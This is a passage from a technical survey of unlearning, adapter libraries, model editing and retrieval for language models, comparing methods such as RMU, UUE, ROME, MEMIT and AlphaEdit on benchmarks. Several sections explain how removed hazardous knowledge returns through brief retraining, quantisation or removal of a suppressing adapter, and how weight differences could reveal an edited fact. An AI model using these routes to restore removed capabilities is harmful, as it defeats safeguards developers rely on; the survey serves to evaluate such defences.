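With Llama 3 8B, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned to lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 per cent. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Correct guesses inflate that figure somewhat. If the original scored 60 per cent on four-option questions, 88 per cent of that would be 52.8 per cent. After subtracting the 25 per cent expected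 from guessing from both scores, 79 per cent of the knowledge would still have survived.

The result was different for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays and then removed them. When they used gradient difference or training on wrong answers, accuracy after retraining was less than 35 per cent of the original, not far above guessing. RMU again failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, TOFU makes unlearning methods look better than they are, because models also learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning.

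Unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Operators often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a case in which quantisation raised an unlearned model's retention of the unwanted knowledge to about 89 per cent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding could erase the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.308 and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.05, both values become 0.30.

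Harmless training can have the same effect. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget certain examples, which lowered accuracy on them to about 50 per cent. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the retain set, and accuracy on the forgotten examples rose to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier that had never seen those examples stayed at 50 per cent.

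Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, offer an explanation. They trained models on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups, and let each group's texts update only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the maskable weights. They therefore knew where the facts were stored and could check whether unlearning changed those weights. Their measure is the chance that a weight that stores unwanted facts shows more sign of change than one that doesn't, so a method that picked weights at random would score 50 per cent. SimNPO, a successor to NPO, almost stopped the model from giving out e-mail addresses but scored only 51.5 per cent. It blocked the answers while leaving most of the stored facts in place.

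### Methods built to last

Unlearning might be harder to reverse if it changes the weights more. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the unlearned weights helps predict resistance to relearning, and they propose methods that increase that distance. Their evidence comes from image classifiers made to forget individual pictures.

It also helps to restrict unlearning to the weights that store the unwanted facts. Boglioni and colleagues tested this with OracleGrad, which applies ordinary gradient difference only to weights already known to store those facts. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and prompted it 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. The OracleGrad model leaked the fewest e-mail addresses, but SimNPO protected phone and licence numbers just as well. Developers of ordinary models don't know which weights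 store which facts, and the researchers conclude that it may be preferable to confine sensitive data to particular parameters or modules during training. Their experiment therefore supports gradient routing and adapter libraries more than it supports unlearning after training.

*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026) traces the routes by which attention layers retrieve the unwanted knowledge and trains adapters to suppress them. It reports strong results on all three benchmarks and less recovery of the knowledge when users change their prompts, but lists stronger guarantees against recovery as future work.

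The boldest claim is that of Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, who report "true erasure". They look for a direction d in the network's activations that marks a subject, such as a particular person, and remove it:

h′ = h − (d · h)d

The method then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the resulting refusals. On TOFU, with 10 per cent of the authors removed, forget quality was about 0.99, almost equal to that of a model retrained without them.

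In a separate test on real people and things, however, only four of nine models met the researchers' standard for true erasure. To meet it, a model must name the subject in at most 5 per cent of answers and give the name little probability early in the answer. Meeting these conditions doesn't show whether brief fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. The suppression is also in an adapter, so any knowledge in the base model's weights is still there.

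### Adapters that hide knowledge

In a library, the adapter holds the knowledge and the operator deletes it. Several unlearning methods use adapters for the opposite purpose:

library: W₀ lacks the topic, and W₀ + BA has it

suppression: W₀ has the topic, and W₀ + BA hides it

Deleting a suppressing adapter therefore brings the knowledge back. Wang and colleagues' own method, UUE, shows how such an adapter works. It adds a square matrix after the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. The matrix multiplies the layer's output h and starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. UUE then calculates the change it needs:

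1. Run the retain texts through the model, record the layer's outputs, and find the directions in which these outputs are close to zero. The matrix N keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions.
2. Run the forget texts. For each output h, find a small addition that makes the original answer more likely. The result, a, is an exaggerated form of the unwanted knowledge.
3. Choose the change that brings the adapter's output as close as possible to −a, the opposite of a. Keep the change small and let it respond only to the directions in N.

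For a single token, the solution reduces to

new output = h − s(h + a), with s = ‖Nh‖² / (‖Nh‖² + λ)

where λ is a penalty on large changes. If a large part of h lies in directions that the retain texts don't use, s is close to 1 and the output becomes −a. If h lies entirely in directions that they do use, s is zero and nothing changes. UUE can therefore remove a topic only to the extent that the model represents it differently from everything it should keep. That is a severe limit for virology, given its overlap with the rest of biology.

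On Zephyr-7B, UUE reduced the WMDP score to 35.4 per cent, about the same as RMU, but kept MMLU at 48.7 per cent, six points higher than with RMU. A low-rank version did slightly better on both, scoring 34.5 per cent on WMDP and 49.3 per cent on MMLU. Even so, the model kept about a third of its hazardous knowledge, measured by how far it scored above guessing, and lost about a third of its general knowledge.

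UUE's forgetting on TOFU was also the best in the comparison, but it was far from complete. When Phi-1.5B had to forget two authors, UUE's forget quality was 0.054, and no competing method exceeded 0.015. With ten authors, UUE's forget quality fell below 0.000001. Part of that drop is because the ten-author test uses 200 questions instead of 40, so it can detect smaller differences.

Wang and colleagues present the removable adapter as an advantage, because the operator can undo a mistake. Li, You and colleagues (2026) go further in *Knowledge Externalization* and argue that permanent changes to a model conflict with privacy rules that require auditable and reversible data management. Reversibility suits access control, but neither hiding data behind a removable adapter nor blocking an adapter in the router satisfies an erasure request.

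An operator could merge the suppressing adapter into the base weights and publish only the merged model. Nobody could then switch the adapter off, but fine-tuning or quantisation could still bring the topic back, as with any other unlearned model.

### False answers, refusals and repairs

*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a LoRA adapter to suppress a fact using only false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." The training makes the false answer more likely, which leaves less probability for the true one. On questions about real-world knowledge, Mistral-7B stopped giving the unwanted answer to 88.5 per cent of prompts and kept 93.7 per cent of its general performance. LoKU, an earlier method that chooses the adapter's starting weights by their importance to the data being forgotten, reached 84.3 and 91.0 per cent. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, LUNE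 blocked the unwanted answer for only 79.4 per cent of them.

The measure counts any answer without the unwanted fact as a success, even a false one. That may be tolerable for a test question about France, but not for a question about a drug dose. Liu and colleagues also train on denials such as "The capital of France is not Paris," but a model that produces such a sentence still reveals the unwanted fact.

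*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) lets the operator choose the reply that replaces the original. Its adapter makes that reply more likely and the original less likely, while preserving the answers in the retain set. Like UUE, it acts only on the part of the input that retained texts don't use.

Repeated requests are also a problem, because each round of unlearning disturbs the results of earlier rounds. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that process both images and text. After several rounds of gradient ascent, forget quality on the first group of requests fell from 0.38 to 0.01. The score rewards well-formed refusals, so the fall may reflect garbled output more than the return of forgotten knowledge.

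Their alternative, LUMoE, leaves the base model unchanged. For each group of removal requests, it trains one LoRA adapter to refuse questions about the material in that group. A separate commercial model identifies the subject of each question. If the subject is on the list of removed subjects, the system switches on the matching adapter. If it isn't, or if the identification is uncertain, the base model answers. When LUMoE misses a match, it gives out material it was meant to withhold, whereas a routing mistake in a library of knowledge adapters usually leaves the user without an answer.

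MAAT, by Yagnik and colleagues, resembles these methods but edits the adapter that holds the knowledge. The researchers first teach a model facts through a LoRA adapter. Then, with the base model frozen, they apply gradient ascent to the adapter, remove the parts that respond most strongly to the unwanted facts, and repair the damage by training it further on the other facts. With Llama 3.2-3B, the model lost 77.4 per cent of the unwanted facts and kept 71.6 per cent of the others. On "why" questions, the figures were 63 and 65 per cent.

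For a library, MAAT could be a quick stopgap while a clean adapter is in training. It is no substitute for retraining, which removes the documents completely and should not harm what the model learned from the others. Yagnik and colleagues also tried negating the whole adapter. This removed 99.8 per cent of the unwanted facts but kept only 0.4 per cent of the rest, because the same adapter held both.

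### A separate set of weights for each document

Smaller units would avoid that loss. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues train an adapter that confines what the model learns from each document to its own small set of parameters. The operator can then instantly remove any combination of documents, and can include a document for one user's question while excluding it for another's in the same batch.

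Grimes and colleagues report strong unlearning on TOFU. That benchmark introduces its fictional authors through fine-tuning, so memory adapters can store information about them separately from the start. This would not be possible for authors who appeared in the base model's pretraining data.

*Microfitting* (2026) stores a complete adapter for every document, so an operator can delete or replace each one separately. But documents in the same training batch share updates to a hypernetwork, so strict deletion has the same problem as in Doc-to-LoRA.

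### What a library can't do

Unlearning after training can make a model less likely to use what it learned in pretraining, which deleting an adapter can't do. It also works on facts that nobody separated in advance, and most versions don't add a router, which could pick the wrong adapter.

That may be enough when people can only type questions into a hosted service. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, but they warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat their retraining test as an attack.

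A developer could combine the two methods by unlearning a topic in the base model and then building a library on top, but training an adapter on an unrelated subject such as cardiology might revive the topic. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, and Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers recovered forgotten examples when trained on unrelated ones. The developer would therefore have to repeat the removal tests with every new adapter switched on.

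The table compares the approaches for a single removal request. The entry on relearning for libraries assumes the base model never learned the topic.

| | Adapter library | Modules trained with the base model | Post-hoc unlearning | Suppressing adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | exact, for data that entered only through adapters | approximate | none, only test results | none, as the base model keeps the knowledge |
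| Cost per request | deleting a file or retraining one adapter | switching off or deleting a module | a short training run | a short training run or, with UUE, a direct calculation |
| Granularity | a cluster, or one document with retraining | sources fixed before training | any material the developer can list | any material the developer can list |
| Side effects | errors in routing, losses in merging | slightly weaker general performance in some tests | damage to related and general knowledge, which can build up | similar damage, but reversible |
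| Resistance to relearning | that of a model without the data | close to data filtering in small models | usually weak for knowledge from pretraining | none against someone who can remove the adapter |
| Planning in advance | the clusters and a clean base model | the division of the training data | none | none |

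## How is a topic updated, and how does that compare with editing facts?

An update has to remove the old version of a topic and put a new one in its place. In an adapter library, one training run can do both:

1. Take the outdated documents out of the topic's cluster and add the new ones.
2. Train a new adapter on the whole cluster, starting from the base model.
3. Swap it for the old adapter.
4. Refit the router.
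5. Ask the system about the new facts, the old ones, and neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same.

When a hospital changes one price out of thousands, training on the whole cluster takes far more computation than continuing to train the old adapter on the new price. But continued training would not strictly remove the old price, and training on such narrow material can make the adapter forget the other prices.

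### A year of news

Fleshman and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting with their news articles from 2020. They added the articles to Falcon-7B one month at a time, in three ways, and after each addition they measured perplexity on the first month's articles.

When the researchers fine-tuned the model on each month's articles in turn, it quickly got worse at predicting articles from the first month. Training one adapter from scratch on all the articles so far worked better, but they report that the adapter's fixed capacity hurt performance. With a separate adapter for each month, perplexity stayed level.

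This result was almost inevitable, because the test always used the first month's adapter, which later months didn't change. The experiment therefore shows what the alternatives lose rather than how well a library answers questions about the news. The library also needs much less training. By December, an operator who retrains on everything each month has trained on 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 months of articles, compared with 12 for separate adapters.

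The experiment doesn't test what happens when a new month contradicts an old one. Suppose an article in March reports that a hospital has 400 beds, and one in September reports 520. The March adapter still holds the old number, which is correct for someone researching the spring of 2020. But the question "How many beds does the hospital have?" fits both months equally well, and AdapterSwap's router has no rule that prefers the newer one. Merging the two adapters would weaken the model's recall of both numbers.

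An operator could add such a rule, or divide the articles by subject instead of by month. Clusters based on dates make news easy to add but hard to correct. With clusters based on subjects, the operator has to retrain an adapter for every addition, but can remove the outdated article at the same time.

### Replacing an expert

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) tested updates with much larger removable parts. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished chat model with seven billion parameters. For each new skill, it trains an expert alongside the frozen original, much as FlexOlmo does. It then combines all the experts into one model and trains a router on 5 per cent of the instruction examples.

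The researchers added experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. When they replaced the programming expert with one trained on newer data with an added stage of reinforcement learning, the programming score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. No other category changed by more than 1.9 points. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised its score from 43.2 to 56.2, and the other categories changed by at most 1.1 points.

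The full model averaged 49.1 across seven categories. A single model retrained on all four skills averaged 47.8 when the researchers repeated only the later stages of training, and 50.5 when they also repeated an earlier stage on large amounts of specialist text.

The main argument for BAR is cost. If a developer adds n skills one at a time and retrains on all of them each time, the total is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

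training runs' worth of data, compared with n for separate experts. For ten skills, that is 55 against 10. Part of this saving is lost because each expert trains next to a copy of the original model, and because the finished model is larger and slower. With only two of the five experts active for each token, the average score fell to 38.8.

BAR is weaker evidence about updating facts, because the model's score on knowledge questions barely changed, from 28.5 before the researchers added any experts to 28.4 afterwards. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, so the model also lost some of its original abilities.

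Replacing an expert can also leave some of its influence in the rest of the model. Reinforcement learning changes the shared attention layers, and BAR averages these changes over all the experts. To remove an old expert completely, the developer has to recalculate the average without it and retrain the router.

### When the base model changes

An adapter library also has to remain usable after the developer replaces its base model, which may happen within months. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that an adapter trained for one model can't be applied directly to another. The product BA responds to particular directions in the old model's internal representations. A new model may represent cardiology along different directions, or its layers may have a different width, in which case the matrices don't fit. BAR has the same limitation, since replacing the original model requires retraining every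 expert.

If the operator still has the documents, the safest solution is to retrain the whole library. Otherwise, *Cross-LoRA* offers a conversion that needs neither training data nor further training. It uses the singular value decomposition to find the main directions of both models' weight matrices, calculates the linear maps that best align them, and passes the adapter through those maps. In simplified form, the converted update is

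ΔW′ = Q(BA)P

where P translates the new model's inputs into the old model's representation, and Q translates the old outputs into the new one. *Cross-LoRA* reports strong transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

*LoRA-X* (2025) prepares an adapter for the move by restricting it to directions that the base model already uses, which related versions of a model tend to share. In its image-generation examples, an adapter for a visual style still worked after conversion to another version of Stable Diffusion. Small conversion errors can leave a style recognizable but make a fact useless, for example by changing one digit of a phone number, so an operator should test a converted adapter on its facts before relying on it.

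Conversion doesn't mix the adapters, so the operator can still delete them separately. But if the developer trained the new base model on more recent web pages, the training data may include material that the operator had already removed from the library. The operator would then have to repeat every earlier removal test.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Retraining an adapter is a lot of work to correct a single date. Model editing instead calculates a small change to the weights that alters one or a few facts.

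Most editing methods treat part of the network as a table of keys and values. A feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns a token's representation into a list of numbers, the key k. The second, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the value v = Wk. When the model processes "The Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value adds stored facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

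In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that matter most for recalling facts. They had GPT-2 XL complete 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject of each, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the network's internal states to their noise-free values, one at a time. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that position, feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention layers only 1.6.

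This doesn't settle where a model stores its facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a rival hypothesis that attention matters more. It also describes work that traces facts to circuits running through both kinds of layer.

ROME (rank-one model editing), the method Meng and colleagues built on their finding, changes W in one middle layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first averages the tower's key over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it inserts the pair:

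Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the edit is complete for this key. The added matrix has rank one, so it is a rank-1 LoRA adapter computed from a formula instead of trained.

The same formula shows what happens to another subject with key k′. Its output moves by the fraction

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

of the full change. Suppose keys have only two numbers, the edited key is (1, 1), and another subject's key is (1, 0). Without C, the other subject would receive half of the change. If Wikipedia's keys use the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, C⁻¹ shrinks the response in that direction, and the other subject receives only 1 per cent. ROME thus protects other facts by writing along directions that few keys use.

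### Thousands of edits

Even a leak of 1 per cent matters after thousands of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of K₁, and R as the difference between the desired values and the current ones, MEMIT adds

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ in ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists that the new fact fits exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error in it in exchange for disturbing old facts less. For a single edit, MEMIT achieves the fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change, with s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A larger constant makes s smaller, so the old facts are safer and the new one is weaker.

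MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it changes six layers. The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what is left, and so on. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7 per cent of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When the researchers made the same edits one after another with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer for 21.0 per cent of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 per cent.

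Updates usually arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to one fact at a time and found that the model's recall of neighbouring facts deteriorated continuously, although the model lost just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed for long sequences, restricts every edit to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. The researchers collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and calculate a projection P that removes every direction these keys use noticeably. Since PK₀ is then approximately zero,

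(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

and the layer's output for those facts stays the same however large Δ is. The unlearning method UUE relies on the same idea.

The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B after it was edited with 2,000 false facts from CounterFact. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one.

| Method | Edit successful | Successful when paraphrased | Neighbouring facts intact |
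|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit still damaged about a quarter of the neighbouring facts that had been intact. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and the neighbours in CounterFact closely resemble the edited subjects.

The unused directions also run out. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the success rates at 2,000 edits and then made more. At 5,000 edits, the rate was between 48 and 49 per cent on all four models tested, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. At 10,000, it rose to 97.8 per cent on GPT-J and 69.4 per cent on Llama-3-8B, but the researchers can't say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the test. Meanwhile, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a general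 test, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model had become worse at deciding which requests to refuse.

AlphaEdit failed from the start on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before passing it on, which may invalidate AlphaEdit's calculation.

### Edits in ordinary use

Near-perfect success rates also depend on how researchers test the edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify the two practices that inflate these rates most. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct earlier words of the answer, so one mistake can't lead to another. The second is cutting the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. Without the cut, an edited model that should have answered "April 1st" went on to say that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

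The researchers collected questions that models had answered wrongly and used editing to correct the answers. They then let the edited models answer freely, and another language model judged the responses. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. FT-M is a form of ordinary fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE keep their edits in added modules.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in sequence, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
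|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but even then it corrected fewer than 30 per cent of the answers.

Newer methods do better. *EtCon* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on the new facts, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model apply them in the answers it writes. In realistic tests with long sequences of edits, its average score for edit success, paraphrases and unrelated questions was 44 to 57 per cent across six settings, and it remained stable up to 3,000 edits. However, it scored only 24 to 34 per cent on the unrelated questions.

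### What else has to change

When a fact changes, others change with it. If a hospital appoints a new head of cardiology, the answers to "Who signs off the rota?" and "Which department does Dr Weber lead?" may change too. An edit changes only the statement the editor wrote. ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model that has learned that Weber heads cardiology may still give the old name when asked who heads cardiology. MEMIT needs a separate edit for the reversed statement.

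The formula explains part of this. ROME attaches the new value to the key for one subject, and a question that starts from a different subject produces a different key. The editor would have to list and edit every consequence. Yang and colleagues mention a standard measure of whether a model can reason with an edited fact but did not test it, so the 69 per cent for ROME covers only the facts themselves.

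An adapter trained on revised documents also learns the consequences that those documents mention. For example, if the new rota lists Weber, the adapter can learn that too. A library of adapters has no advantage over fact editing for consequences that no document states, because the model still has to work them out.

### Edits kept in side modules

Some methods fall between editing and a full library. They leave the original weights alone and store edits in added modules. GRACE, for example, saves the internal activation that an edited question produces and a replacement value. If a later question produces a similar activation, GRACE substitutes the value. This protects unrelated answers completely but makes the lookup fragile. When Yang and colleagues put a task instruction before each question and changed nothing else, GRACE's success rate fell from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent.

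Other methods try to recognise paraphrases more reliably. MELO stores groups of edits in small LoRA blocks and finds the right block through an index of the edited questions. ELDER mixes several LoRA adapters for each edit and trains a router to choose similar mixtures for similar questions. WISE edits a copy of one feed-forward matrix and uses it only when the copy's response suggests that a question concerns an edit. MEMOIR adds a layer and stores each edit in a small subset of its weights, chosen by features of the question. All of these methods have the same routing problem as an adapter library, but for single facts instead of topics.

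*LOKA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) treats an update as unlearning and learning together. The researchers argue that these two tasks conflict when a method handles them separately. LOKA distributes the changes over several memory units, retrieves the most relevant unit for each question and combines it with the original model. A trained router controls whether the memory is used at all. If the router wrongly leaves the memory unused, the user gets the original model's outdated answer.

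Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, build the memory into the model during pretraining. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has a table of a million memory slots in place of one feed-forward layer, and each token reads only a few of them. To teach the model a fact, they update the 500 slots that are most specific to it, according to the score

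score(i) = (share of reads that go to slot i) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and nᵢ the number of those batches that read slot i. With 1,000 sample batches, a slot that receives 2 per cent of the reads and appears in nine batches scores 0.09. A slot that receives 5 per cent but appears in every batch scores zero, so training leaves it alone.

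After the researchers taught the model 1,000 facts in sequence, its score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a LoRA adapter and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning. This is a large improvement over a single adapter that learns everything in turn and always stays on. But a library also avoids most of that adapter's forgetting, because it switches the new adapter off for other questions.

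Sparse updates are harder to delete than adapters. The operator could save the old contents of the 500 slots and restore them later, but updates for other facts may have changed some of the same slots by then. If each fact used 500 random slots, only about 61 per cent of the first fact's slots would remain untouched after 1,000 facts.

### Overwritten, but not shown to be deleted

An edit makes a new answer more likely for certain prompts. The CounterFact test counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit can therefore pass with probabilities of 0.3 for the new answer and 0.2 for the old, even though a model that samples its answers would still give the old one a fifth of the time. A prompt that describes the subject without naming it may also produce a key that the edit hardly affects. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface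 compliance" for edited models that repeat a new fact without learning it.

The old fact may also survive elsewhere in the network. Meng and colleagues recovered less than half of the lost probability by restoring one layer's state, and they suspect that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Editing the layer where edits work best therefore doesn't prove that the other layers have lost the fact.

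In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening its internal representation and truly forgetting it. They conclude that local edits are precise but depend on isolating a fact cleanly, which is only approximately possible in large models. None of the methods they reviewed, including edits, achieved true forgetting.

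An edit can draw attention to what it was meant to hide. If the original model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the edited ones. After a ROME edit, the difference is a single rank-one matrix. A skilled attacker could use it to calculate the key and perhaps identify the subject.

### One fact, a few thousand or a whole topic

Editing is a reasonable way to fix one wrong fact, as long as the operator tests the edit on answers the model writes freely. Edits will fail fairly often, but the operator can discard a failed edit and try again from the original weights.

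For a few thousand facts, the evidence is against making edits in sequence. An operator using MEMIT should keep the original model and a full list of edits, and apply the whole list at once whenever it changes. Each version then starts from the original weights, so edits removed from the list don't affect it. Small adapters, which did well in Back and colleagues' phone-book test, may still be better if the system can select the right one.

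The editing methods ROME and MEMIT need each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle, is in, Paris". A whole topic doesn't fit this format. A treatment guideline, for example, also contains reasons, exceptions and procedures, which an adapter can learn directly from the text.

Editing could still help a library while a new adapter is in training. A ROME edit has the form of a rank-1 adapter, so the operator could store it as a separate file, switch it on together with the outdated adapter, and delete it when the new adapter is ready. The operator shouldn't edit the base model itself, because every adapter depends on the base model's weights staying the same.

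## Would a searchable document store do the job better?

An operator can also keep a topic's documents in a searchable index instead of training the model on them. When someone asks a question, a search program copies the relevant passages into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents the vendor did not train on.

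A typical system splits the documents into passages and indexes them by their words, by embeddings or by both. For each question, a retriever finds the few passages that match best, and the language model reads them along with the question. The operator can delete a document by removing its passages from the index, or update it by replacing the file and indexing the new version. Neither step involves training. A hospital could also apply AdapterSwap's access rules to passages instead of adapters.

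A strict deletion must also cover saved prompts and answers, and the word counts that keyword search uses to measure how rare a term is. An embedding model fine-tuned on the documents needs retraining, just as a library's router does.

The retriever can pick the wrong passage, and the model will then quote it. But the system can show users the passage, so they have a chance to notice the mistake, whereas an adapter gives them nothing comparable to check.

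### Reading a text or remembering it

Back and colleagues compared adapters with retrieval and with putting the full text in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent on QuALITY, the multiple-choice test, and word overlap with reference answers on NarrativeQA, the test about longer stories. Llama means Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen means Qwen3-8B.

| Arrangement | QuALITY, Llama | QuALITY, Qwen | NarrativeQA, Llama | NarrativeQA, Qwen |
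|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 32.0 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Three adapters, merged | 42.4 | 46.3 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Retrieved passages | 63.8 | 64.5 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| Full text in the prompt | 70.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Three adapters and retrieved passages | 60.3 | 64.3 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| Three adapters and full text | 69.2 | 76.3 | 38.8 | 37.2 |

With Llama on QuALITY, retrieval improved on the base model three times as much as the adapters did. Splitting the text across adapters explains only part of the difference, because a single adapter trained on the whole text also scored below retrieval on both tests.

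Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside the text. The NarrativeQA results support this, but on QuALITY the adapters slightly lowered Llama's scores, whether it was given retrieved passages or the full text.

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports larger gains. Its method trains a rank-2 adapter on each Wikipedia passage. The retriever finds three passages as usual, but the system loads their adapters instead of copying their text into the prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Llama-3-8B scored 22.8 with the text, 35.6 with the adapters and 45.6 with both. The three setups ranked in the same order on the other three tests with this model.

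These are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer) and recall R (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the reply):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1. The reply "The answer is Paris" has a precision of one quarter and scores only 0.4, although it is just as correct. Adapters trained on short questions and answers tend to produce short replies, so this measure favours them.

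Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore used another language model to judge whether each reply contained the right answer. By this measure, adapters alone did not consistently beat retrieved text, but using both together still worked best. On questions about events too recent for the model to have learned in pretraining, the model was much worse at combining facts from several passages with adapters alone than with retrieved text.

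The NarrativeQA scores also measure word overlap, so some of the gain from adding adapters there may come from the style of the answers, and some may come from a general skill at reading. In the experiment by Pulici and colleagues, when the prompt contained the relevant article, an adapter trained on a different article gave most of the benefit of one trained on the relevant article. An operator might therefore get much of the advantage of a hybrid by training one shared adapter on public texts and keeping all the private facts in the index. Deleting a document would then still require no training.

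### When an adapter repays its training

Retrieved text makes every prompt longer. An adapter takes a lot of computation to train, but only needs training once and then works with short prompts. Back and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on 30 questions about one NarrativeQA story. Putting the full story in the prompt took longest, because the model processed thousands of tokens again for each question. Merged adapters took less time in total if the program loaded them all into the GPU's memory beforehand, but loading them from disk for each question was considerably slower.

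The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the adapters. Response times also depended heavily on software. Without an optimisation called Flash Attention, the model took about twice as long to answer identical prompts with a single adapter as without one. With the optimisation, the adapter version was faster.

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* estimates when the training pays for itself. For a document of d tokens, generating practice material and training the adapter costs about as much computation as processing 12d tokens. If the system would otherwise put t documents of that length in each prompt, every question saves t × d tokens. The adapters break even once

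questions per document > 12 / t

That is two questions per document with six documents per prompt, or four with three documents, the number used in the paper's experiments. The actual time saved was modest. Llama-3-8B took 2.66 seconds per question on one test, including the time to load and merge adapters, compared with 3.03 seconds with retrieved text.

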